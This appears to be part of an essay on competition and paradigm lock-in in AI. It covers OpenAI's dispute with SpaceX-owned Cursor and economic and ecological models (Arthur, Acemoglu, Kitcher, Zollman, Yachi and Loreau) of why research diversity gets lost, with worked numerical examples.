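### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

Cursor is a tool in which programmers write code with help from several companies' models. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI had a limited time to cancel the contract after a change of ownership. It said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor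 due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that he put OpenAI's models at only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Programmers could still have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and Anthropic offered more computing power to run its Claude models in Cursor. Because Cursor had several providers, the threat of losing OpenAI's models was fairly mild. An application that relied on OpenAI for everything would have had 11 weeks to rebuild around another model.

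In the end, OpenAI extended the November deadline instead of cutting off access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, OpenAI's newest models. The agreement also strengthens protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used. Limits on distillation protect a developer's investment, but they close off one of the cheaper ways for a newcomer to catch up.

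Even under the new agreement, SpaceX has a financial reason to steer programmers towards Grok, because it now owns both the Grok models and Grok Build, a popular tool that sells access to Grok's rivals. Vipra and Korinek warned that model developers could extend their power into the applications built on their models. Grok Build has said that it is "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models", according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

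## Can one AI paradigm shut out its rivals for good?

Programmers who use Grok Build can switch between OpenAI's models and SpaceX's, but they stay within the same paradigm because both companies build on the transformer. Whether later generations could change paradigms depends on how one technology comes to dominate and what it takes to replace it.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how one technology can exclude another. He first circulated his model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The working paper begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once chance puts enough drivers on one side, the rest join them, though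 neither side is better.

Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more useful as more people adopt them. Engineers learn from each version and improve the next. Compatibility can have the same effect. The reference article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge if more connecting railways use it.

In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Half are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half are of type S and naturally prefer B. If nA and nB are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

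| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Type S | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The numbers r and s show how much each past adopter adds to the payoff. A type S adopter abandons B once A's payoff is higher, which happens when

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s.

Type R adopters likewise choose B over A when nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r. Beyond either threshold, every new adopter picks the leading technology, so its lead can only grow.

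Suppose A and B are two ways of building AI. Before anyone has adopted either, text laboratories value A at 10 and B at 7, while robot laboratories value A at 6 and B at 10. Each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of its technology for later adopters. Robot laboratories then switch to A when it has over 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 more adopters than B, and text laboratories switch to B when it has over 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 more adopters than A.

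Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A wins if it gets 41 ahead before B gets 31 ahead, which has a 31 ÷ (31 + 41), or about 43%, chance of happening. Yet B would be the better choice for the group, because the natural values average 8.5 if everyone ends up with B, compared with (10 + 6) ÷ 2 = 8 if everyone ends up with A.

Chance matters much less when one type is more common. The online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for this case. If 55% of arrivals are text laboratories, A's chance of winning rises from 43% to more than 99%, although B would still be slightly better on average. So a market can settle on the worse technology quite predictably.

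Lock-in can happen even when all adopters are alike. Suppose A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.3. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever tries B. B would have caught up with A if each had been adopted ten times.

Escape becomes more expensive the longer it is delayed. In the example with two kinds of laboratory, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would be enough to bring a robot laboratory back to B when A is 41 ahead. When A is 200 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 16.

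The model produces permanent exclusion because its payoffs rise without limit and its adopters never choose again. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. They can also survive if users' needs differ enough. Cotton mills used both ring and mule spinning machines into the 1920s because the mule, though less efficient, could handle a wider range of cotton. Unlike the model's adopters, AI laboratories choose again each time they train a new model from scratch. A new technology can also break in if it is good enough. If 300 laboratories use A, a newcomer has to start out 30 points better than A did.

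### Light-water reactors

Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) uses this theory to explain why light-water reactors dominate nuclear power. These reactors use ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, or gas and graphite. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

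The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines and spent heavily on developing them. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a large head start, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Cowan concludes that the market settled on a technology that experts considered inferior.

The Navy was a huge customer with good reasons for its choice, unlike the small accidents in Arthur's model. But it was choosing an engine for submarines, and electricity companies ended up with the same type of reactor. The judgement that light water was inferior is also hard to verify, because no other design received comparable investment. Light water's dominance made the alternatives rare and expensive, but they remained available. Canada built its power stations around heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones, both with government backing.

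### The hardware lottery

Video game players had an effect on AI rather like the Navy's. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many units. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors. But training a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors did this slowly because data had to pass through a single channel to and from memory. Through the mid-1980s, most mainstream researchers worked instead on symbolic AI, which applies hand-written logical rules. Symbolic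 programs ran well on existing machines and were well suited to LISP and Prolog, the field's favourite programming languages.

Graphics processors, developed for games and animation, turned out to be good at doing many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

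Chip companies then began designing hardware specifically for neural networks, which strengthened the advantage. Developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, according to Hooker, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods they expect to last. This puts unusual methods at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, which were meant to help image-recognition systems cope with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips researchers now use.

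Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, points out that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already work. He worries that specialised chips may rule out other methods too early, but he also gives a commercial reason to keep chips flexible. AI models change within months, so a chip built around the transformers of 2020 may soon be obsolete.

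### Unification around the transformer

By 2022 transformers led the main benchmarks for language, image recognition and speech. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves of unification in AI. Around 2015, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, pushed other methods to the edges of the field. Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh different parts of their input, then displaced other kinds of neural network.

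The paper's explanation fits Arthur's model well. Programmers have spent years building software for neural networks, and researchers have developed an intuition for making them work. Anyone who tries a different method has to do without both, so they are less likely to get a result that justifies the expense. A new method may therefore do worse in a comparison because nobody has refined it.

There is some evidence that this happens. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, seemed to have fallen behind transformers at recognising images. When researchers gave them some of the engineering improvements that had accompanied transformers, they became competitive again on large image collections. Part of the transformer's lead came from the effort people had put into it. Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as brain cells do, could use much less energy, but they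 run poorly on standard hardware and have never been widely adopted.

Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that unification has benefits. A specialist in images can now read a paper about language and borrow its techniques without the separate training this used to require. A successful rival would have to match the transformer's performance and also make up for the loss of these shared methods.

### Has AI research become narrower?

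Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure the effect on what researchers study. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on the website arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. They used an algorithm to identify topics, such as medical imaging or online advertising, by grouping words that tend to appear together in the papers' summaries. After discarding vague topics, they had 557.

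They calculated diversity in three ways. One measure used only balance. The Rao-Stirling index combined balance with the disparity between topics. The economist Martin Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has, so a tiny but unusual field counts as much as it would if it had many papers.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure grew mostly in earlier years and then levelled off. The results were broadly similar when the team changed how it selected papers and identified topics, though a few versions showed a decline. Overall, the results are stronger evidence that diversity stagnated than that it narrowed.

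Company research was narrower. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, those with company authors scored lower on every measure of diversity. They concentrated on deep learning and the computing it needs, while other papers covered health, ethics and older methods more. Among 188 organisations, companies still tended to score lower after adjusting for how much each organisation published, but most of the estimates were imprecise. MIT, Stanford and two other leading American universities were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft, so being a company does not fully explain narrow research.

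Topics are also a poor measure of paradigms. A paper on medical scans and one on advertising fall under different topics even if both use the same kind of neural network. Measured diversity rose fastest while deep learning was taking over, which suggests that the study mostly recorded the spread of one paradigm into new uses. The share of topics linked to symbolic methods fell over the period, but the total number of AI papers grew so quickly that the number of papers on symbolic methods may still have risen. The data are also out of date, since they end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

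### Was anything better lost?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, is the most influential criticism of this line of thought. It separates three situations that writers on lock-in tend to confuse. In first-degree path dependence, history determines the outcome, but no better one was available, as when a country drives on the left. In second-degree path dependence, people later regret the outcome, but they chose sensibly given what they knew. In third-degree path dependence, people could have known at the time that a better alternative was available and worth its cost, but they failed to choose it.

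Only the last is an error that somebody could have fixed, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought it rare. If switching to a better technology is worth more than it costs, someone can usually profit by arranging the switch, for example by lending the new machines or guaranteeing early customers against loss. They also disputed the standard example, the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Arthur calls it "manifestly inefficient" and cites a report that typists were 35% faster on August Dvorak's rival layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak and that some of it came from tests in which Dvorak himself was probably involved.

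Their criticism weakens any claim that AI researchers are wrong to use transformers, because nobody has shown that another paradigm would now do better for the same money. The neglect of neural networks in the 1970s was probably second-degree path dependence too. Nobody could have trained a large network on the computers of the time, and few people had reason to think anyone ever would.

This objection weakens the argument about later generations less than it weakens Arthur's examples. That argument concerns needs nobody can foresee, so it doesn't require anyone to have chosen foolishly. A generation that sensibly drops an alternative still leaves its successors without it. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that keeping alternatives also costs money, and that an outcome is inefficient only compared with something people could have achieved. That seems right, so the case for keeping a paradigm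 has to rest on a reasonable guess about its future value. They also expect someone to profit from a switch, but that profit is harder to collect when the people who would benefit have not been born.

### The return of neural networks

Neural networks are the best counterexample to permanent lock-in. Symbolic AI had the funding, the programming languages and most of the researchers, yet it lost its dominance. When suitable chips appeared, researchers could still read the neural network papers from the 1980s. In terms of Arthur's model, the new hardware improved neural networks so much that symbolic AI's larger following no longer mattered.

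However, Hooker counts about three decades between the main algorithms and their wide acceptance, and the chips that ended the delay came from an unrelated industry. In an earlier case she describes, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s but could not get parts made precisely enough. After he died in 1871, nobody carried on the work, and others had to rediscover his main ideas about a century later.

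A rival to neural networks would now face a much larger incumbent than neural networks did when they made their comeback. Symbolic AI never had hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips and data centres behind it. But the chips used for neural networks can run many kinds of program, and a rival that also relies on multiplying large tables of numbers could take them over.

### Today's rivals

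Most of the current alternatives do that. State-space models, such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of its work, while a state-space model's work only doubles. But a fixed-size summary loses details, and state-space models are worse than transformers at copying a passage they saw much earlier.

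Hybrid models combine the two. IBM's Granite 4.0 family, released in October 2025, includes models with about nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released a month earlier, replaces attention in three-quarters of its layers with a substitute that needs less computation. Hybrids suggest that a rival can enter a paradigm piece by piece, using the same chips and much of the same software. This makes entry easier than in Arthur's model, where each adopter has to choose one technology. It may also mean that the dominant paradigm absorbs its rivals before they develop independently.

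Most chatbots write one word-piece after another. Diffusion language models instead start with masked or scrambled text and fill it in over several rounds, working on many words at once. In 2025 the Chinese research model LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as a standard model of similar size, and Google demonstrated an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion. LLaDA generates text in a new way, but it uses a transformer to fill in the words, so it is only partly a new paradigm.

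World models learn, usually from video, to predict how a scene will change, so that a robot can compare possible actions before it moves. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then, with only 62 hours of robot recordings, used it to plan simple movements such as picking up an object. V-JEPA 2 differs from a chatbot in its data and purpose, but both contain transformers.

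Funding for these alternatives varies widely. Inception, an American company that sells diffusion language models, raised $50 million in November 2025. AMI Labs, which the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun founded to build world models, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Training a leading model costs so much that only AMI Labs could perhaps afford to test its approach at full scale. By early 2026, none of these alternatives had entirely replaced attention in a leading general-purpose model.

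In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of rival, a "society" of small specialised models. A simple general model would, for example, split a question about a new drug between a legal model and a biochemistry model. Developers would train each specialist on exercises generated from explicit knowledge, such as a map of how medical facts relate. They argue that this would use far less energy and let organisations replace one specialist without retraining the rest.

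This is a proposal, and the evidence for specialists is mixed. Belova and colleagues point to AlphaGeometry, a system that solved olympiad geometry problems using a purpose-built logical engine. In July 2025, however, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the whole International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Small language models are also usually transformers, so a society of them would add more diversity in training data, size and ownership than in architecture.

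### Would automated research revive neglected paradigms?

AI systems that do research could change how hard it is to revive abandoned ideas. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* warns that AI for science mostly reinforces existing frameworks, but it also gives reasons for hope. AI systems have no career invested in one method, and the scientific record they learn from includes abandoned ideas, which they could match with current problems far more thoroughly than a person could.

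The paper's best example is the work of Haithem Taha, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, who used a neglected nineteenth-century principle of mechanics to develop a new theory of how wings produce lift. It covers shapes that the standard theory cannot handle, including wings without a sharp rear edge. Taha spent years reading the history of mechanics before he had anything to publish. An automated researcher could do that reading quickly, so few funders would object to the time it took.

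But AI systems probably do not escape the habits of the field as completely as the paper suggests. They learn from far more code and papers about transformers than about spiking networks, so they will probably be better at improving transformers. If AI research assistants help most where there is already a lot of work to build on, each past adopter adds more to a technology's value, which raises r and s in Arthur's formula. Doubling both from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the leads that cause lock-in from 40 and 30 to 20 and 15. If the assistants were equally good with unfamiliar methods, past adopters would add less value and lock-in would require larger leads.

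The effect also depends on which cost holds a paradigm back. AI can already write much of the software that a neglected method lacks, and it could adapt capsule networks to modern chips more cheaply than a team of specialists could. It does much less to reduce the cost of manufacturing a new chip or training a model at full scale. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI takes over the making of software, control over the infrastructure and knowledge behind that work becomes more important. The companies with most of that infrastructure and knowledge already sell transformers and will presumably direct most of their automated research towards improving them. Small trials of neglected paradigms will therefore probably become much cheaper, but a trial large enough to threaten the transformer will still need a backer with hundreds of millions of dollars.

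## Why might researchers and firms keep too few alternatives alive?

Until the first decade of this century, almost all transport research went into petrol vehicles, although cleaner cars were widely expected to have a large market one day. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, uses this case to introduce a problem missing from Arthur's model of adoption, in which adopters pick whichever technology suits them best at the time. The scientists in Acemoglu's model look ahead and know that a change may be coming, yet they still neglect the technology that people will need after it.

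### A scientist and a planner

In his simplest example, a scientist divides one unit of time between a technology in use and a dormant one. Spending time x on a technology improves it with probability h(x), with diminishing returns to time. An improvement raises quality from 1 to 1 + λ. In the second period, the dormant technology replaces the other with probability p. Before then, other people improve on any success with probability v, and if they do, the scientist earns nothing more from it.

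Improving the technology in use pays immediately. It pays again in the second period if there is no switch and nobody has overtaken the scientist, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − v). Improving the dormant technology pays only if there is a switch and nobody has overtaken the scientist, which has probability p(1 − v). The scientist does best when moving a little time from one technology to the other would gain exactly as much as it loses. If h′ is the extra chance of success from a little more time, this happens when

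h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x)·p(1 − v).

A social planner, who cares about total output, also counts what other people build on the scientist's work. The planner's condition is

h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) + (1 − p)v(1 + λ)] = h′(1 − x)[p(1 − v) + pv(1 + λ)].

Suppose the chance of success is the square root of the time spent. If A is the bracket on the left and B is everything that multiplies h′(1 − x) on the right, the dormant technology gets B² ÷ (A² + B²) of the time. With p = 0.5, v = 0.5 and an improvement step of 20%, the scientist has A = 1.25 and B = 0.25, which gives 3.8%. The planner has A = 1.55 and B = 0.55, which gives 11.2%. Other values of v give these shares for the dormant technology:

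| Chance that others improve on a success (v) | Scientist's choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 12.3% |

The scientist and the planner agree when nobody else will improve on the scientist's work. They disagree only because later improvements reduce the scientist's income but benefit society. These improvements reduce the income from work on the dormant technology more, because an improvement to the technology in use has already earned something before anyone overtakes it.

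At v = 0.9, the scientist's choice gives a 5% chance that the dormant technology has improved by the time of the switch. The planner's choice raises this to 35%, while lowering the chance of improving the technology in use from almost 100% to 94%. Expected output is only about 5% lower under the scientist's choice than under the planner's, because most of the value still comes from the technology in use.

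Researchers in a fast-moving field have less private incentive to prepare for a switch, even though society has slightly more reason to want them to. AI looks like such a field, because the lead on Epoch's index of model capabilities has changed hands about once every seven weeks. A company that improves a rival to the transformer for use in five years can therefore expect someone to overtake it before it earns anything from that work.

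However, the example assumes that others are equally likely to improve on a success in either technology. If everyone else is working on transformers, a company with an unusual method may have it to itself for years, which is a reason to try it.

### What the result depends on

The published version of Acemoglu (2012) also develops a fuller model with many products, each with a version in use and a successor. Scientists choose whether to work on versions in use or on successors. A patent earns money until someone improves the product further or buyers switch to the successor. Each successor can fall only a fixed number of steps behind the version in use, because progress on one partly carries over to the other. In this model, the market can settle into a state in which nobody works on successors.

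Moving a few scientists to successor technologies would raise long-run growth, but only if switches to them are frequent enough. Under Acemoglu's assumptions, the threshold is at least the rate at which research improves products, so switches must be more frequent than improvements. This condition is hard to meet in AI, where models improve within months but transformers have dominated for years.

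The two versions have different implications for a fast-moving field. In the two-period example, nobody can improve the dormant technology unless the scientist succeeds first. In the fuller model, a neglected technology benefits from much of the progress on its rival even if nobody works on it. AI paradigms probably vary in how much they benefit this way. State-space models benefit a good deal because they can use the transformer's chips and much of its software. Spiking networks run poorly on those chips and benefit much less, so neglect probably does them more damage.

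Both versions also depend on how patents work. A laser company owes no royalties to Einstein's heirs, though it uses his physics. Acemoglu notes that a patent system that required royalties for every such use would remove the problem, but would be very hard to run. The problem would also disappear if new inventions did not replace old ones. He also warns against arguing from hindsight, since a few cases in which more varied research would have been useful do not show that it was worth its expected cost beforehand.

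Defenders of consolidation can also use his reasoning. A company that expects to make the later improvements itself will earn money from them, so its choice is closer to the planner's. Google's experimental diffusion language model and Meta's world model both came from very large companies, which fits this argument. But a company gains less from a new product that mainly takes sales from its existing one. A dominant developer might therefore study alternatives yet release them slowly.

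### Researchers with other motives

Acemoglu finds that differences among researchers can partly remedy the problem. Some are unusually good at work on the dormant technology, some think a switch is more likely than their colleagues do, and some enjoy unfashionable problems. If their abilities or beliefs vary enough, a few will choose the dormant technology even though most researchers would be worse off doing so. He shows that this variation raises growth when it is just large enough to draw a few people away from the technology in use. With much more variation, nearly half of all scientists could leave it, and growth might not rise.

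An employer that maximises profit would want these researchers to return to the main technology, though society may benefit more from the work they chose. Acemoglu sees this as a possible justification for universities and independent laboratories, where researchers can follow their own interests. But universities do not always produce varied research, and Klinger and colleagues found that MIT and Stanford were among the narrowest institutions in AI. Private investors can also disagree with the majority, as those who put about $1 billion into AMI Labs and its world models presumably did.

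Unusual researchers may also help conventional ones. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a field with "mavericks", who avoid approaches others have already tried, and "followers", who build on them. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and mixed groups were ideal in many areas of research.

### Dividing a research community

Patents and profits can narrow research, but the philosopher Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that scientists who care only about the truth can also end up working on too few theories. He imagined that at noon on 23 April 1787, an experiment by the chemist Antoine Lavoisier shifted the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston, the old theory of burning, to 51–49 against. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch as soon as they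 heard the news. Each chemist's choice would be reasonable, but nobody would still be working on phlogiston, even though it had almost as much support as its rival.

A community can benefit from people who persist with an apparently weaker theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and later geologists accepted that continents move.

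Kitcher worked out when a community should divide. Suppose N chemists can use two methods to find the structure of a molecule, and only one of the methods can succeed. With n people working on it, a method succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly effort pays off. If p₁ is the chance for the better method and p₂ for the other, the best number of people on the better method is

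n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

and the community should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

With 100 chemists, k = 0.05, and methods with 60% and 20% chances, the formula assigns 61 people to the better method and 39 to the other. This gives a 74% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 100 use the better method. With only 20 chemists, all of them should use the better method, because even the twentieth adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of success, slightly more than the 1.0 that a first person would add on the other method.

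Ambition can lead some scientists to work on a less promising method. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a university lecture, summarises another of Kitcher's conclusions, that scientists who seek fame may produce more successful science than those who seek only truth. Suppose everyone using a successful method is equally likely to get the credit. When all 100 chemists use the better method, each has a 0.6% chance of fame, while one who switched alone would have a chance of almost 1%. Chemists would keep switching until about 15 had moved, which raises the community's chance of success to 70%. Competition for credit therefore achieves much of the benefit of dividing researchers between methods, but leaves too few on the weaker one.

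These figures assume that the first few people on a method achieve the most. Kitcher also considered methods that make little progress until they reach a critical mass. If half the community is more than enough to exploit either method fully, the community should still divide. If even the whole community is barely enough, everyone should join the better method. In AI, small trials of a new architecture are cheap but full-scale ones are not. Dividing researchers among small trials makes sense under either assumption. Dividing the budget for one full-scale trial between two paradigms could leave both trials too small to show anything.

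### Communities that share less

Researchers may also drop an alternative because they learn too quickly about one another's results. Suppose ten laboratories are considering a new architecture, and the first two get poor results by bad luck. If the other eight hear at once, they may all stay with transformers, and nobody will produce the results that would correct the mistake. If they hear more slowly, some will test the architecture themselves and may find that it works.

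The philosopher Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study how scientists share experimental results. In some settings, a community whose members knew less about one another's results was more reliable but took longer to reach the right conclusion. This trade-off held up well across the simulations.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that strong initial beliefs can also keep rival theories alive, because stubborn scientists do not give up after a few bad results. But when limited communication was combined with extreme beliefs, scientists disagreed indefinitely instead of settling on the truth. Zollman concluded that a community needs diversity for long enough to test the options properly, and should then give it up.

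*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) questions how widely the benefit of limited communication applies. That benefit can depend on a model's settings, and a real research community usually cannot tell which settings describe it. The benefit of temporary diversity is more robust and appears in many different models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that habit, errors in passing on information and sparse social networks can all help groups in the same way, by keeping several solutions available while the group decides.

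AI researchers compare models on the same benchmarks and post papers online before journals review them, so one disappointing result can discourage a whole field. Commercial secrecy may accidentally protect some variety, but it also makes companies repeat one another's failures.

Zollman's conclusion only partly supports a duty to later generations. The scientists in his model can drop an alternative because they are looking for one right answer that does not change. Later generations may face new problems for which a rightly rejected method could be useful.

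### When more diversity is worse

Even a planner who cares about the distant future should sometimes specialise. Jeroen van den Bergh's *Optimal diversity* (2008) weighs returns to scale (the extra benefit of putting more into one option) against recombinant innovation (combining existing technologies to make something new). The best choice may be an even split, an uneven split, or putting everything into one option, depending on the conditions. When specialising is best, it matters only in some cases which option the planner chooses.

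Zeppini and van den Bergh (2013), in *Optimal Diversity in Investments with Recombinant Innovation*, worked out a more general version. They give the example of a car company that invests in petrol and electric engines and may combine them in a hybrid. In their simplest case, if a share a of the budget goes to one technology and the rest to the other, the total benefit is

V = aˢ + (1 − a)ˢ + Cˢaˢ(1 − a)ˢ.

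The first two terms are the benefits of the original technologies, and the third is the expected benefit of combining them. The number s measures returns to scale, so doubling the investment in a technology multiplies its benefit by 2ˢ. C measures how much combining the technologies is likely to add. Investing everything in one technology gives V = 1.

With C = 1 and s = 1.2, an even split gives 1.06, which is 6% better than specialising. With s = 1.5, it gives 0.83, which is 17% worse. The two choices are equal when s is about 1.27. If returns to scale are constant or decreasing, an even split is at least as good as specialising, even with no prospect of combining the technologies.

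A token investment in a second technology can be worse than none. With C = 1 and s = 1.2, putting 5% of the budget into it returns slightly less than specialising, because the amount is too small to benefit from scale and unlikely to lead to a combination. In Acemoglu's example, the planner would spend 11% or 12% of the time on the dormant technology, because the first hours achieve the most. How much to spend on a neglected AI paradigm therefore depends heavily on whether small efforts produce results.

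Hybrids of transformers and state-space models show that AI paradigms can be combined, but C is hard to estimate for a combination nobody has tried. Returns to scale are also uncertain. Serving more customers with one model spreads its training cost, which favours specialising, but each further increase in training may improve the model less than the last.

Zeppini and van den Bergh also consider a case in which accumulated investment in the two technologies makes a useful combination of them more likely. A longer time horizon then favours splitting the budget. A government planning for the next century could reasonably support two paradigms where a company planning for the next five years would choose one. But if returns to scale are high enough, specialising remains better however long the horizon.

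## When does diversity work as insurance?

A planner who expects no benefit from combining two AI paradigms might still keep both in case one fails. Ecologists call the same idea in nature the insurance hypothesis. It holds that an ecosystem with more species functions more steadily in a changing environment, and sometimes better, because some species keep functioning when others fail. The effect depends on how differently the species respond to change and on how their contributions combine. AI systems meet these conditions in some uses but not in others.

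### Yachi and Loreau's model

Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, modeled the idea mathematically. In a meadow, for example, each species has a productivity between 0 and 1 that varies from year to year. The model draws species at random from a larger pool and gives the meadow's total productivity over time for any number of species.

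The result depends on how the species interact. Under what Yachi and Loreau call dominance, the species best suited to this year's conditions crowds out the rest, so the meadow is as productive as its best species. Under equivalence, the species barely affect one another, and the meadow's productivity is the average of theirs. Real ecosystems probably lie in between. The table shows both cases for species whose productivities vary independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much productivity fluctuates.

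| Number of species | Mean (dominance) | Variance (dominance) | Mean (equivalence) | Variance (equivalence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.027 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.008 |

In both cases, productivity fluctuates less when there are more species, which Yachi and Loreau call the buffering effect. Mean productivity also rises with the number of species, but only under dominance. This performance-enhancing effect requires a mechanism that favours whichever species is doing best at the time, such as competition for light. Neither effect occurs if all the species rise and fall in perfect step, however many there are.

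The last few species to disappear matter most. Cutting the meadow in the table from 100 species to ten lowers its mean productivity under dominance from 0.99 to 0.91, and cutting it from ten to one lowers productivity to 0.50. An ecosystem like this can lose most of its species with little visible effect and then decline abruptly. If the model applies to AI, a field with a handful of leading developers and one main paradigm is already at the point where each further loss would have a large effect.

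### How correlation limits the benefit

Ecologists call the fall in variability the portfolio effect, after the investment portfolios whose theory Harry Markowitz published in 1952. Suppose n parts contribute equally to a total, each has variance s², and each pair has correlation r, which is 1 if the two always move together and 0 if they vary independently. The variance of the sum contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², one for each part paired with each other part. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

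s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

Splitting a total equally among four independent parts cuts its variance to 25% of what it would be with a single part, but only to 70% if each pair of parts has a correlation of 0.6. Adding more parts then barely helps, because the variance is still 60.4% with a hundred parts and cannot fall below 60%, which equals the correlation. Four parts with this correlation reduce the variance only as much as about 1.4 independent parts would, and an unlimited number only as much as about 1.7.

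Parts that move in opposite directions would do better still, since two parts with a correlation of −1 cancel each other out. But Hector, Hautier and colleagues (2010) explain in *General stabilizing effects of plant diversity on grassland productivity through population asynchrony* that many parts cannot all move opposite to one another. If B and C both move opposite to A, they must move together. Among four equally variable parts, the average correlation cannot be lower than −1/3.

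When the parts are unequal, each part's variance counts in proportion to the square of its share. This follows from the general formula that Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues apply to fisheries in *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America*. If the parts are independent and equally variable, the fraction of variance that remains is the sum of the squared shares, which is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Five AI providers with 20% each would have 20% of the variance of a single provider. If one had 80% and the others 5% each, they would have 65%. So the index also measures how much insurance is missing, but only if the providers fail independently.

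A mix of AI models can vary less than the best single model and still be a worse choice. Suppose the best model scores 90 on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10, and four weaker models each average 80 with the same standard deviation. In a bad year, two standard deviations below average, the best model scores 70. An equal mix of the other four also scores 70 if they vary independently, but only about 63 if their correlation is 0.6. With that correlation, choosing the mix over the best model lowers the score by ten points in an average year and by about seven in a bad one.

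### Salmon in Bristol Bay and the Snake River

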